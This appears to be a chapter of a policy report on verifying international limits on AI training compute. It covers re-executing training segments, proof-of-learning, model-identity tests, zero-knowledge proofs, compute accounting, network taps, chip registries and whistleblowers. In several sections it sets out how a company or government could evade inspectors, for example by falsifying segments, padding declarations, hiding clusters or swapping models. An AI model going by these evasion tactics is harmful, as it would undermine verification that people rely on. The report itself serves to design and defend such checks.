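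Governments may also want some of this work done because the same hardware would make models harder to steal. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure*, a call for information, invites responses from specialists in Confidential Computing and verification. Baker and colleagues expect that, without a major effort, features built into AI chips will probably have flaws that nobody can repair, though they say existing features might prove secure enough. They would back up the chip features with separate devices, including network taps that record traffic between machines, and with small trusted clusters that both sides secure.

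## Checking that a record matches what was computed

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip that signs it. A verifier who doubts the chip can re-execute part of the declared work on other machines and check whether the results match.

### Repeating part of the run

The company in the example saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, so its run divides into 1,000 segments of 10 billion tokens each. A check would go like this:

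1. During training, the company sends the verifier a hash of each checkpoint, along with hashes of the code, the settings and the data in the order the run used it.
2. After the run, the verifier picks some segments at random. Suppose one of them is segment 417.
3. The company loads checkpoint 416, the code and the data for segment 417 onto a trusted cluster. The verifier compares the files with the hashes it already holds.
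4. The cluster trains for 1,000 steps and arrives at its own version of checkpoint 417.
5. Software measures how far apart the two versions are and reports whether the difference falls within an agreed tolerance.

To measure the difference, the software treats the 200 billion weights as the coordinates of a point and calculates the distance between two points. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, divide that distance by how far the weights moved during the segment:

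error = distance between the two end points ÷ average distance moved from the start.

If the weights moved 100 units in both the original training segment and the repeat, and the two end points are 2 units apart, the error is 2 per cent. Training on different data would usually produce a larger error. Suppose the company declared 8 trillion tokens but trained on 10 trillion, spreading the extra 2 trillion evenly over the run. Every segment would have used 25 per cent more data than declared, so repeating any one of them could reveal the false declaration.

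The third step is the hardest to arrange. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". This cluster also needs chips that can reproduce the company's training, which could be difficult if the company uses its own unusual hardware. In that case, Choi and colleagues suggest that the company could repeat the segment itself and save checkpoints more often. A single step of the example run takes 100 chips about five minutes, so the verifier could check some of the shorter stretches between checkpoints on much less hardware.

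### From ownership disputes to treaties

The idea began as a way to settle who owns a model. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) pointed out that the real owner has the checkpoints and data order from training, which a thief who steals the final weights doesn't have. The owner can therefore prove ownership by letting a verifier use these records to repeat parts of the training.

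In their version, the verifier repeats the segments from each pass through the data in which the weights changed most, rather than choosing segments at random. Honest training tends to change the weights in small steps, so a forger's errors should be easiest to see in the large ones. The verifier also runs a statistical test to confirm that the starting weights look random. If the owner started from an existing model instead, that model needs its own proof, and so does every earlier model it was built from.

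Jia and colleagues tested the method on two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, each trained for 200 passes over 50,000 images. One checkpoint per pass was enough to tell an honest repeat of the training from an unrelated model. Developers commonly save that many, so the proof needed no extra storage for checkpoints.

Against a thief, who wants to avoid the cost of training, proof-of-learning only has to make forgery at least as expensive as honest work. But a government hiding a forbidden run might pay twice the cost of training for a convincing false record. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapts the method to that kind of opponent. Chips would save a copy of part of the model's weights at random moments and store its hash. For each snapshot, the company would have to supply a training record that leads to it, and the two sides would check the record in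 a trusted cluster. The snapshots tie the record to the chips that did the work, which a hash supplied by the company can't do.

Shavit's paper presents a high-level design without experiments and lists the problems that others would have to solve. One is that AI chips also run jobs such as climate models, which a chip can't easily distinguish from training. But Shavit notes that the verifier has an advantage, because the company has to commit to its record before it knows which tests the verifier will run. The verifier can keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

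### Why an honest repeat doesn't match exactly

Computers store most of a model's numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, a machine that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

A GPU carries out thousands of additions in parallel and may combine the results in whatever order they finish. Another type of chip may divide the work differently. Either can change the result slightly, and these differences grow during training because each step starts from the weights that the last one produced.

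Jia and colleagues measured this growth on a scale where 1 is the distance between two independently trained models. Repeating a single step of ResNet-20's training gave an error of 0.001. Repeating all 78,000 steps, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order, gave an error of about 0.96, which is almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would be. A verifier therefore has to restart from a declared checkpoint every so often, before the error grows too large for the comparison to be useful.

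Software can force a chip to use repeatable operations, but the benefit was limited. The error over the full run fell to about 0.57 for ResNet-20 and didn't fall for ResNet-50. Training also slowed, and the model lost more than one percentage point of accuracy.

The verifier can allow for the noise by repeating some segments that it knows to be honest, noting the largest error, and setting the tolerance a little above it. Honest segments must rarely fail at this tolerance, because the verifier checks many of them. If 1 per cent of honest segments fail by chance, a check of 30 would produce at least one false alarm 26 per cent of the time. To keep that figure below 1 per cent, no more than about one honest segment in 3,000 could fail. The verifier can also repeat a segment that fails, since chance noise will probably differ on the second attempt and a false declaration will fail again.

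The alternative is to remove the noise. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), the trainer calculates with more digits than the final result needs and then rounds, which removes most small differences. When a number is so close to a rounding boundary that two chips might round it in opposite directions, the trainer records which way it rounded, and the verifier's chip rounds the same way. This method exactly reproduced the training of ResNet-50 and a 117-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2 across three types of Nvidia GPU.

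Exact replication would make the verifier's work much simpler, because the verifier could compare hashes without having to agree on a tolerance for numerical differences. If the final hashes of a 1,000-step segment differed, the two sides could compare hashes at the halfway point, then keep halving the part that contains the first difference. They would find the first mismatched step in about ten comparisons.

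The example model is about 1,700 times as large as that GPT-2, so the method still has to be shown to work at scale. There is some reason for optimism, since Baker and colleagues note that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini models on fully deterministic infrastructure, using Google's own chips. GPUs run faster when additions can finish in any order, so a company that uses them would probably lose speed by making its results exactly reproducible.

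### How many segments to repeat

If f of the 1,000 segments are false and the verifier repeats n segments, the chance that it misses every false one is roughly (1 − f/1,000)^n. The figures below use the exact formula, which accounts for the verifier never picking the same segment twice.

| False segments in 1,000 | Chance that 30 random segments include a false one | Segments needed for a 95 per cent chance |
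|---|---|---|
| 200 | 99.9 per cent | 14 |
| 100 | 96 per cent | 29 |
| 10 | 26 per cent | about 260 |
| 1 | 3 per cent | 950 |

Repeating 30 segments takes 3 per cent of the original training compute. In the example, this would cost about $500,000 and use 1,000 chips for ten days. Repeating 260 would cost $4.4 million and take the same chips three months. A verifier could afford that for a few suspicious runs, but would need a very large cluster to do it for every run in a country.

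The table assumes that the verifier recognises every false segment it repeats. If the tolerance is so loose that half of false segments pass, the chance of catching at least one of ten with a sample of 30 falls from 26 to 14 per cent.

Repeated cheating is more likely to be caught. If a company falsified ten segments in each of five runs and the verifier sampled 30 segments each time, the chance of catching it at least once would be 78 per cent. Choi and colleagues assume an opponent that cheats only when it expects to keep looking compliant, and even a modest chance of discovery might be enough to deter it. But a government that needed only one forbidden model might accept the 26 per cent risk of being caught in a single run.

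### Small amounts of forbidden data

These odds matter most for a rule that bans a particular kind of data, such as instructions for making weapons. The verifier can search the declared dataset for banned material, but if the company trained on material it left out of the declaration, the verifier has to detect its effect on the weights.

Suppose the company secretly adds 1 billion tokens, one for every 10,000 it declares. If it uses them all in one segment, they make up about a tenth of that segment's data, and repeating the segment would probably reveal a mismatch. But a sample of 30 segments has only a 3 per cent chance of including that one. If the company spreads the tokens over the whole run, each segment contains 1 million extra tokens among 10 billion. The record of every segment the verifier picks is then false, but the effect may be smaller than the normal variation between two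 honest repeats.

Choi and colleagues added either 50 per cent more data of the same kind or 5 per cent of a different kind (computer code) to one segment, and re-execution detected both additions. Even the smaller addition was 500 times the share in the spread-out example. They acknowledge that their method wouldn't detect a modest amount of extra data in a few segments.

Exact replication would help detect undeclared data spread thinly through training, because a single extra token would almost certainly change the final hash, but it wouldn't help if the data were concentrated in a segment that the verifier never repeats. Re-execution therefore suits rules about total compute or the bulk of the training data. For a ban on small quantities of dangerous text, testing the finished model for the forbidden ability is likely to be more useful.

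### Cheaper tests for every segment

Researchers have forged training records that pass the checks first proposed for proof-of-learning. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed as unsolved how to make proof-of-learning resist deliberate cheating and how to make it work at large scale.

Choi and colleagues responded with a stricter standard, proof-of-training-data. The company has to convince the verifier that the declared data, and no substantially different dataset, produced the model. They proposed tests that take little enough compute to run on every segment, so the verifier can re-execute only the suspicious ones.

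One test prevents the company from choosing its initial weights or the order of its training data. A public formula turns the hashes of all the training data into a random seed, which determines both. Changing one character in one document produces an entirely different order. The company can add a short random number of its own to run several experiments on the same data, but it can't control the result. A verifier who has only the hashes of the data can still recalculate the seed.

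Another test uses the model's memorization of its training data. Just after training on a passage, a model predicts it slightly better than similar passages it has never seen. The advantage is greatest at the next checkpoint and then fades. For each training segment, the verifier takes a small sample of the declared data and measures how well the checkpoints before and after the segment predict it. If the expected improvement is missing, the later checkpoint probably wasn't trained on that data.

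The main experiments used a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. By sampling 1 per cent of the data, the researchers could detect when a segment had skipped as little as 5 per cent of its declared data. They also found the memory effect in Pythia, a family of public models whose developers published the exact order of the training data. The effect was stronger in larger models, which is encouraging for a treaty on frontier AI, but weaker near the end of training, when the weights change less.

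The verifier can also plot how far the weights moved in each segment and look for sudden jumps. Excluding re-execution, the new tests together use 1.3 per cent of the original training compute, which costs about $220,000 for the example run.

These tests have a serious gap because the verifier can check whether a model has memorized declared data, but can't check for passages the verifier doesn't know exist. The seed test also requires the company to have all the data before training starts. In reinforcement learning, a common part of post-training, the model produces much of its data during training, so nobody can fix the order in advance. The company can use a new seed for each large batch of data that arrives, but this doesn't work when the data depends on the model's latest answers. For that case, Baker and colleagues suggest examining how the program generates the data, but nobody is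 known to have tested this method against a determined cheat.

They also collect further constraints that an honest record should satisfy:

- The performance of successive checkpoints should improve roughly as scaling laws predict. These are the measured relationships between a model's performance and its size, data and compute.
- The company should be able to reproduce intermediate results, such as the gradients (the calculated directions in which to adjust the weights), as well as the checkpoints.
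- A number supplied by the verifier partway through a run should affect later results, which would prove that the company calculated them after receiving it.
- The training program should have the normal structure of such programs, with separate parts for measuring the model's error, calculating the gradient and updating the weights. The verifier could then replace the gradient calculation with its own trusted version and see whether the results agree.

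A check on the country's total compute would also help, because a company that had to account for all its chips would have little computing power left to prepare a forgery. The verifier could also keep programs in secure storage and re-examine them when its methods improve, so a government planning a violation would have to worry about future tests as well as present ones.

Nobody has proved that any combination of these tests is sufficient. Baker and colleagues describe them as heuristics that leave room for new attacks, and Choi and colleagues call their tests an opening proposal. Passing the tests therefore makes a false record less likely but does not rule it out. A treaty would need researchers on both sides to keep trying to break them.

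### Checking which model produced an answer

Re-execution also works on a deployed model. The verifier takes a logged prompt and answer and checks whether the declared weights would have produced that answer. Checking one answer takes much less computation than repeating a segment of training.

Exact matches are still unreliable. *DiFR* (2025) reports that 1,000 runs of the same prompt gave 80 different outputs, even though every run used the model's highest-probability token at each step. Once one token differs, the rest of the text can differ too. To keep a small difference at one token from affecting the rest of the comparison, the paper's method runs the logged prompt and answer through the model in one pass instead of generating the answer again. The verifier then measures, token by token, how far the answer departs from what the declared model and settings would have produced.

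The test could detect within 300 tokens of output that a provider had compressed its model to 4 bits per weight. Given one answer from the compressed model and one from the declared version, it would rank the compressed model's answer as more suspicious over 99.9 per cent of the time. The provider doesn't have to do any extra computing. Compression may not breach a treaty, but it changes a model's outputs only slightly, so a test that detects it should also detect a completely different model.

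Sampling works well here too. If 1 per cent of the company's answers came from an undeclared model, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95 per cent of the time, even if the company produced millions of answers that day. Checking 300 answers of 300 tokens each takes one chip about 90 seconds, not counting the time to process the prompts. The difficulty is that somebody has to keep the prompts until the verifier chooses its sample.

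Baker and colleagues think exactly repeatable inference is feasible. They identify six causes of variation and a remedy for each.

| Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The software picks tokens at random | Record the random seed and use it again |
| A mixture-of-experts model handles a request differently depending on the others in its batch | Repeat the whole batch |
| Rounding depends on the order of additions | Use whole-number arithmetic, which gives the same sum in any order |
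| The chip cuts off numbers that exceed its maximum | Let them wrap round to the bottom of the range, like an odometer |
| The two sides round divisions differently | Agree on one rounding rule |
| A chip makes a physical error | Repeat the calculation, since such errors are very rare |

A verifier without access to a model's weights has to rely on its answers alone. Commercial customers are in the same position, and a reseller can advertise one model but supply a cheaper one. An earlier study cited in *One Token Is Enough* (2026) found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave outputs statistically incompatible with the original weights. *One Token Is Enough* itself proposes identifying a model from the distribution of its single-token answers.

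*API-TAIL* (2026) tested another method on real services, 17 offering a Qwen model and 9 offering a Gemma model. Across four sets of tests, the highest false-alarm rate for any honest service ranged from 0.2 to 6.9 per cent. A customer who can switch supplier may tolerate a rate of 6.9 per cent, but a verifier who tested 100 honest services at that rate would wrongly suspect about seven of them.

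Detection is harder if the provider swaps the model only some of the time. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) examined conversations in which an intermediary replaced some or all of the replies. After eight replies, the test caught every case in which all the replies were replaced, 78 to 79 per cent of cases in which about half were replaced, and 35 to 36 per cent of cases in which about a quarter were replaced. When run separately on 340 conversations with no replaced replies, the test raised a false alarm in 2 to 7 per cent of them.

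The paper also found that what counts as a deviation depends on the measurement used. Some measurements detect a switch to a different model, while others also detect a change in how the provider runs the same model. Treaty drafters would have to decide whether changes in how a model is run matter to them, or an ordinary software update could look like a violation.

Results can be better if the auditor can take part in producing the text. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), each model has its own secret list of tokens, and the auditor counts how many of them appear in a summary, much as a watermark detector does. On mathematics tasks, with the false-alarm rate set at 1 per cent, the method caught every case in which a provider claimed to use a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model but used a 3-billion-parameter one. The best of three alternatives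 caught 64 per cent. As with other watermarks, the result depends on who holds the secret lists.

The tests that use the weights are more accurate, and for a treaty they also have the advantage that they can check past answers. A company could recognise a verifier's test questions and answer only those with the declared model. It would find it harder to prepare for a random sample of past answers whose hashes it had already handed over.

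### Proofs that don't reveal the model

Both kinds of re-execution require loading the weights onto a machine that the two sides trust. A zero-knowledge proof would remove that requirement. For inference, the company would prove that the weights matching a published hash or similar commitment produced a given output from a given prompt. For training, it would prove that the committed data and starting weights, under the declared training rule, produced the committed final weights.

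To build such a proof, software rewrites the calculation as a very large set of equations, usually in whole-number arithmetic. If the company changed one intermediate value, at least one equation would no longer hold. The proof system combines the equations so that a single error would show up at almost any point the verifier checked. The verifier can then check a few random points instead of repeating the calculation.

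In 2023, Shavit and Choi et al. both considered cryptographic proofs too slow for large-scale training. Proofs of inference have since come closer to practical use. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove inference for a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, the 200-billion-parameter model in the example would need nearly four hours, while an ordinary pass over 2,000 tokens would take one chip about two seconds.

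Proofs of training lag far behind. Kaizen, which Abbaszadeh and colleagues also published in 2024, needed 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million parameters, using 16 images at a time. The proof was 1.63 megabytes and took 130 milliseconds to verify, however many steps it covered. The example model is 20,000 times larger, and its run has 1 million steps. If proving time per step grew only with the number of parameters, proving the run would take about 570,000 years on the same equipment. The true figure would be far higher because each step processes 10 million tokens.

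| | Re-execution of 30 segments | Zero-knowledge proof of the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing in the example | 3 per cent of the training compute | At least 570,000 years at Kaizen's speed |
| Share of the run covered | 3 per cent | All of it |
| Who needs access to the weights | A cluster that both sides trust | Only the company |
| Small numerical differences | Need a tolerance or exact replication | None, if the company trains in the proof's arithmetic |

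On that generous estimate, even a proof system a million times faster than Kaizen would take more than half a year to prove the example run, though the company could divide the work among many machines. The proof would cover every declared step, so the company couldn't include a false segment and hope the verifier didn't check it. The proof wouldn't show that the data was harmless unless the company also proved something about its contents, such as that no document matched a list of forbidden texts.

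Proofs are more realistic for spot checks on a deployed model. If each proof takes four hours, proving a sample of 300 answers would take 100 machines about 12 hours and cost $2,400 at $2 per machine-hour. Re-execution could check the same answers in 90 seconds, but some governments might accept the extra time and expense to keep a rival's inspectors away from the weights. Before generating the answers, the company would have to set up the deployed model to run in arithmetic that the proof could reproduce exactly.

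## Finding computation that was never recorded

A verifier could re-execute every segment of every declared run, find that they all match, and still miss a model that the company trained without declaring it. To look for omissions, the verifier adds up all the computing that the company's hardware could have done and subtracts the declared uses. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting.

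The method suits compute because thousands of chips are much harder to hide than data or algorithms. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that compute is easy to quantify and that only a few companies have much of it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes that outsiders can also measure compute before there is a finished model to test.

### Ninety days of one cluster

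The accounts of the example cluster for 90 days might look like this.

| Item | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Capacity (10,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours) | 21.6 million |
| Declared training run | 8.3 million |
| Other declared uses | 10.4 million |
| Unexplained | 2.9 million |

At the 4e14 FLOP per second that each chip achieves in practice, the unexplained time could have produced

2.9 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4e14 ≈ 4.2e24 FLOP.

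That is less than half the treaty's threshold of 1e25, and there may be an innocent explanation. Chips break, wait for data and stand idle between jobs.

But if three clusters each had a remainder of this size, the total would be about 1.25e25 FLOP, enough for a forbidden run. One cluster could reach the same total in three quarters by saving a checkpoint at the end of each quarter and resuming from it in the next. The verifier must therefore add up the remainders across clusters and over time, and the error it can tolerate on each cluster shrinks as the number of clusters grows.

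| Clusters of 10,000 chips | Largest unexplained share of each cluster that keeps the 90-day total below 1e25 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32 per cent |
| 3 | 11 per cent |
| 10 | 3.2 per cent |
| 100 | 0.3 per cent |

A wrong assumption about efficiency could hide more computation than the visible gap does. The accounts are based on the chips reaching 40 per cent of their peak speed. If the company secretly reached 50 per cent on all its work, it could finish everything it declared in 15 million chip-hours instead of 18.7 million. It would then have 6.6 million chip-hours to spare, enough for 1.2e25 FLOP at the higher speed, while the accounts still showed a gap of only 2.9 million.

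Baker and colleagues estimate that efficiency can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. They suggest that the verifier assume the best efficiency achievable in practice, so that a company can't free up chip time for hidden work by improving its software. An honest company that only manages 40 per cent would then be unable to account for all of its chip time. The verifier could help it improve, or pay for the improvement, but few governments would want to make a rival's AI clusters more efficient.

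The company could also pad its declarations by declaring one job twice, or by adding calculations whose results are never used and skipping them when the job runs. The verifier can search for near-duplicates and examine the code for pointless steps, though Baker and colleagues expect the pointless steps to be harder to catch. Work unrelated to AI, such as a climate simulation, needs its own checks. The verifier could re-execute part of the simulation, or the treaty could require such work to run on ordinary processors.

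### Power meters

The accounts are only as good as the evidence for the totals, which comes from several sources.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power measurements | Whether known chips were busy, and roughly how hard they worked | The purpose of the work | Basic meters exist, but methods for inferring computation from power are unfinished |
| Samples of network traffic | What data and programs passed between known chips | Activity inside a chip, and traffic that bypasses the tap | Experimental |
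| Chip registries and inspections | Where chips are and who owns them | Unregistered chips, and what registered ones do | Inspections could start now if governments granted access |
| Satellite images | Possible data centres | Disguised or dispersed sites, and what any site does | Available now |

Power measurements can show whether the chips were idle during the unexplained chip-hours. Suppose a chip draws 700 watts when busy and 100 when idle. Over 2.9 million chip-hours, busy chips would use about 2 gigawatt-hours and idle ones about 0.3. The whole cluster would use 15 gigawatt-hours if it were busy for all 90 days, so a meter accurate to 1 per cent could detect the difference.

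Estimating how many operations the chips performed is harder. The energy per operation depends on the type of arithmetic, the chip's speed, its cooling and even the weather. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, its engineers saw output vary by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day. Training programs also recalculate some intermediate results instead of storing them, so the chips perform more operations than the formula 6 × parameters × tokens gives. A company could pass off hidden work as recalculation unless the treaty capped how much recalculation was allowed.

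Baker and colleagues also suggest comparing power use over time with the pattern that each declared job should produce. They leave open whether a company could run a job in fewer chip-hours while preserving its power pattern.

A few standard meters can measure a whole data centre's power use, but the verifier must then subtract the power used by cooling and other equipment, which introduces error. Measuring each chip separately avoids this error, but it may require manufacturers to redesign the servers and would take millions of sensors across all data centres. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators, perhaps by checking whether the cooling equipment matches the metered power.

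### Network taps

Baker and colleagues propose using network taps to keep a random sample of the traffic between machines. The sample would include kernels, which are the small programs that specify a chip's calculations. The verifier would rerun some of the kernels on trusted chips and then check whether the sample as a whole fits the declared job, though nobody has yet worked out how to do that final check.

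A tap between individual chips would capture the most, but data moves there at around a terabyte per second through proprietary connections, and the memory sits in the same package as the chip. Connections between servers carry about a tenth as much data and are easier to modify, but a tap there would miss data exchanged between chips inside the same server. Even at that rate, a tap that kept everything would fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds.

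Taps also conflict with Confidential Computing, which may encrypt the traffic. The company would have to either turn the encryption off or share its keys with analysis chips that it supervises on its own site, so a treaty can't simply require every safeguard at once.

A tap that can send data as well as copy it might support a simpler test. The tap would fill the cluster's memory with random numbers and then read them back. If the chips returned nearly all of the numbers, their memory would have had almost no room for another model at that moment.

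Scher and Thiergart consider it especially promising to limit the connections between chips instead of reading the traffic. Inspectors would divide the cluster into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links out of it. When the example cluster serves customers, each group produces about 32,000 tokens, or 130 kilobytes, per second, which is well within a limit of one megabyte per second. To train one model across the groups, each group would have to share its proposed changes to 200 billion weights. At 2 bytes per weight, that is 400 gigabytes, which would take more than four and a half days to send, compared with three seconds for an ordinary training step. A single group working alone could do only about 4e23 FLOP in 90 days.

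Such a limit would help companies prove that a set of chips is only running finished models. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* says companies should be able to prove this, among other claims. But researchers are developing ways to train with far less communication, so the limit would have to leave a wide safety margin.

Funding for this work has been modest. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for secure devices that attach to AI chips, and an expected $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for a broader set of hardware mechanisms. Scher and Thiergart thought one version of the attached device could be designed and tested in under two years and then fitted to existing chips.

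### Following chips from the factory

Meters and taps cover only clusters that the verifier knows about. To find hidden ones, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips through the supply chain rather than searching for secret buildings. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors have few places to start. Inspectors could also visit declared data centres now, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave.

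A registry would list each chip's owner and location, and inspectors would check a random sample. Suppose it lists 4 million chips, of which 10,000 have been moved to a hidden cluster. If inspectors asked to see 1,200 chips, they would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one missing chip.

One missing chip proves little, because honest owners also lose and scrap chips. If 1 chip in 1,000 had disappeared innocently, a sample of 1,200 would include about one missing chip, compared with about four if there were also a hidden cluster. With a sample of 10,000, inspectors would expect 10 missing chips without a hidden cluster and 35 with one, which is too large a difference to blame on chance. Inspectors would need to give little notice, or the owner could bring chips back for the visit. The chips would also need identities that are hard to copy, so that nobody could present a cheap chip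 under a missing one's number.

The registry has two obvious gaps. The first is the millions of chips sold before any treaty. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could perhaps locate many of them, but a government could build a hidden cluster from the rest. The second is that a treaty might exempt small owners to spare universities and start-ups. If the exemption covered sites with fewer than 1,000 chips, a government could split the example cluster across eleven sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that training across many locations is becoming more practical, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

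Satellite images, including infrared images that show heat, can direct inspectors to suspicious buildings. The largest AI data centres are easy to see, but the example cluster draws only 7 megawatts plus cooling, which an ordinary factory might also use, and a government could put it underground. Baker and colleagues therefore treat images as a supplement. Images are useful partly because hiding a data centre from them creates other evidence. For example, very few companies have built data centres underwater, so a government that hired one would have to trust the company's employees to keep quiet. Purchases of specialised equipment and unexplained spending could also point to a hidden site.

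Inspectors could visit new buildings during construction to check that they match the declared plans, as the IAEA does with nuclear facilities. These visits could reveal a room large enough for an undeclared cluster.

### People who know

A large AI project involves many people, any of whom might report a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these counts don't include everyone who built or maintained the data centres.

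Even a small chance that each person will report a hidden run adds up across a large team. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent. If the government confined the secret to 20 people, that chance would fall to 18 per cent. AI systems that take over more of the engineering would make such small teams easier to arrange.

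In practice, people don't decide independently, because punishing one whistleblower can silence the rest. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. Either way, staff who fear dismissal for talking to an approved evaluator are unlikely to approach a foreign inspector.

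Baker and colleagues propose sending employees on regular visits to an office that the verifier has secured. If everyone goes and every visit is the same length, the employer can't tell who reported something. Financial rewards might help too. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that their information leads to, and awarded about $600 million in 2023.

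Employees can help without knowing that anybody broke the rules. A technician might see a declaration that a server hall stood idle in May and remember replacing overheated parts there that month. Interviews can also expose false declarations, since people who have agreed on a false story may contradict each other about its details. Baker and colleagues note that better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but they don't recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

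AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who work alongside staff, question them and examine the equipment could make an unapproved run extremely hard to hide. That is plausible at sites where inspectors work, but they are less useful for detecting runs at sites they don't know about. National intelligence agencies can help find those sites because they can intercept communications and recruit informants without the other government's cooperation. The IAEA has often learned of violations from them. A weaker state would have to rely on an ally's intelligence and decide whether to believe it.

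Evidence from people matters most where the technical evidence is weakest. In the invented example of a regime that catches 40 of every 100 hidden clusters, adding an independent source that catches half of all hidden clusters would raise the figure to 70. A spy or whistleblower could also expose attempts to tamper with the meters.

### Disclosing what the compute is for

Some proposed rules go beyond the size of a training run and restrict how a company divides its compute. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that frontier companies regularly report how much compute they use for AI research and development, safety research and serving outside customers. Independent auditors would check the reports, ideally with government support. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and wants companies to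 slow down as soon as possible. He reports medium confidence in his argument.

He argues that nearly every rule for slowing AI development, short of switching off the chips, can be broken on unmonitored compute. For example, if a rule made a company wait before using a new model internally, auditors would have to confirm that no internal job was running the model, that the company wasn't using the public version for research instead, and that all compute was accounted for. Even a rule that only requires safety measures has this problem if the penalty for lacking them is a pause in training, because somebody has to verify the pause.

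Lifland also argues that delaying training runs isn't enough if research continues at full speed. Better algorithms would pile up unused, and a company could make a sudden leap once it got permission to train. Rivals could also steal the algorithms in the meantime. He therefore prefers to limit research compute directly, and mentions a cap of 10 per cent as an example.

For the example cluster, 10 per cent is 2.2 million chip-hours in 90 days, which is less than the 2.9 million that are unexplained. Accounts accurate enough for a threshold of 1e25 FLOP on one cluster would therefore be too inaccurate for this cap, because the company could more than double its research without anyone noticing.

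The categories are also hard to separate, because power readings and traffic patterns may not distinguish serving a customer from generating training data. The AI Futures Project's earlier post *How to pace the US frontier* points out that a company could have an outside customer generate the data and then buy it from that customer. The post suggests banning companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' conversations.

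Safety research poses a different problem, because much of it also makes models more capable and the company understands its own work better than any auditor. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code from their safety compute, which avoids having to judge the purpose of the work. A company that used this compute to improve its products would share the improvements with its competitors. But companies might keep their best models and methods out of safety research, which would make the research less useful. The post suggests starting with 5 per cent of compute and raising the share to perhaps 25 per cent if the arrangement works.

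No published reply to Lifland's proposal is known as of late November 2026. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues had already supported faster development of verification technology, but they weren't sure that the benefits of slowing AI, the proposal's wider aim, would outweigh the costs, particularly if governments regulated badly. The Institute for Progress, where Fist and Khan work, would act only if automated AI research crossed a defined danger threshold. It would then encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to other uses. This more cautious plan would still require someone to check where the compute went.

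### A threshold that means less each year

The main objection to counting compute is that better algorithms achieve the same result with less of it. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, plausibly every 5 to 14. Its data ended in 2023, so the present rate could be different.

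At that rate, the 4.2e24 FLOP left over in the example would be enough in ten months to train a model as good as one that takes 1e25 FLOP today. In two years, 1.25e24 FLOP would be enough. The two-year figure would be about 3.6e23 FLOP if the true halving time were 5 months, and about 3e24 FLOP if it were 14 months.

Governments can revise the threshold, and the EU's AI Act already allows the Commission to amend its 1e25 figure as algorithms and hardware improve. Two rival states would find this harder, since both would have to agree to each revision and the one with better algorithms might gain from delay. They could write a schedule of reductions into the treaty, but that schedule would depend on a forecast with a wide margin of error.

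A lower threshold is also harder to verify. At 1.25e24 FLOP, the verifier could tolerate an unexplained share of at most 4 per cent on a single 10,000-chip cluster, down from 32 per cent, and only 0.4 per cent on each of ten clusters. A hidden cluster could exceed the threshold in a month with only 1,250 chips, drawing less than a megawatt excluding cooling. The rule would also cover many more companies and universities.

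Baker and colleagues accept that no treaty could hold back a fixed level of capability forever. They think verification should cover the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities become cheap enough to spread. If preparing took longer than expected, states could slow the fall in cost by limiting chip production and purchases, and perhaps the large experiments that companies run to find better algorithms. A verifier enforcing a limit on experiments would need the research compute figures that Lifland wants companies to disclose.

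## The cost to the privacy of users and data subjects

Compute accounts consist of chip-hours, power readings and token totals, which reveal almost nothing about individuals. Other checks need the text that people typed or that others wrote about them, and somebody has to store that text until a verifier requests it.

### Whose data the records hold

Users are the most obviously exposed. In a June court filing, OpenAI (2025) described hundreds of millions of people using ChatGPT for things like household budgets, wedding vows and questions about a relative's illness. Prompts also describe people who never used the model. In the bank's log, for example, most of the personal details in the loan officer's request are about the customer.

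Training data describes many more people. Most of them have no relationship with the company and no way of knowing that their names are in the data's 10 trillion tokens. European law calls anyone described by personal data a data subject.

Employees appear in the logs too. The bank's log shows what the loan officer changed and when. A verifier who only needs to know that a person approved the offer could see a code instead of the officer's name. But the employer can still read its own logs, and a record of who opened which file could help it identify a whistleblower.

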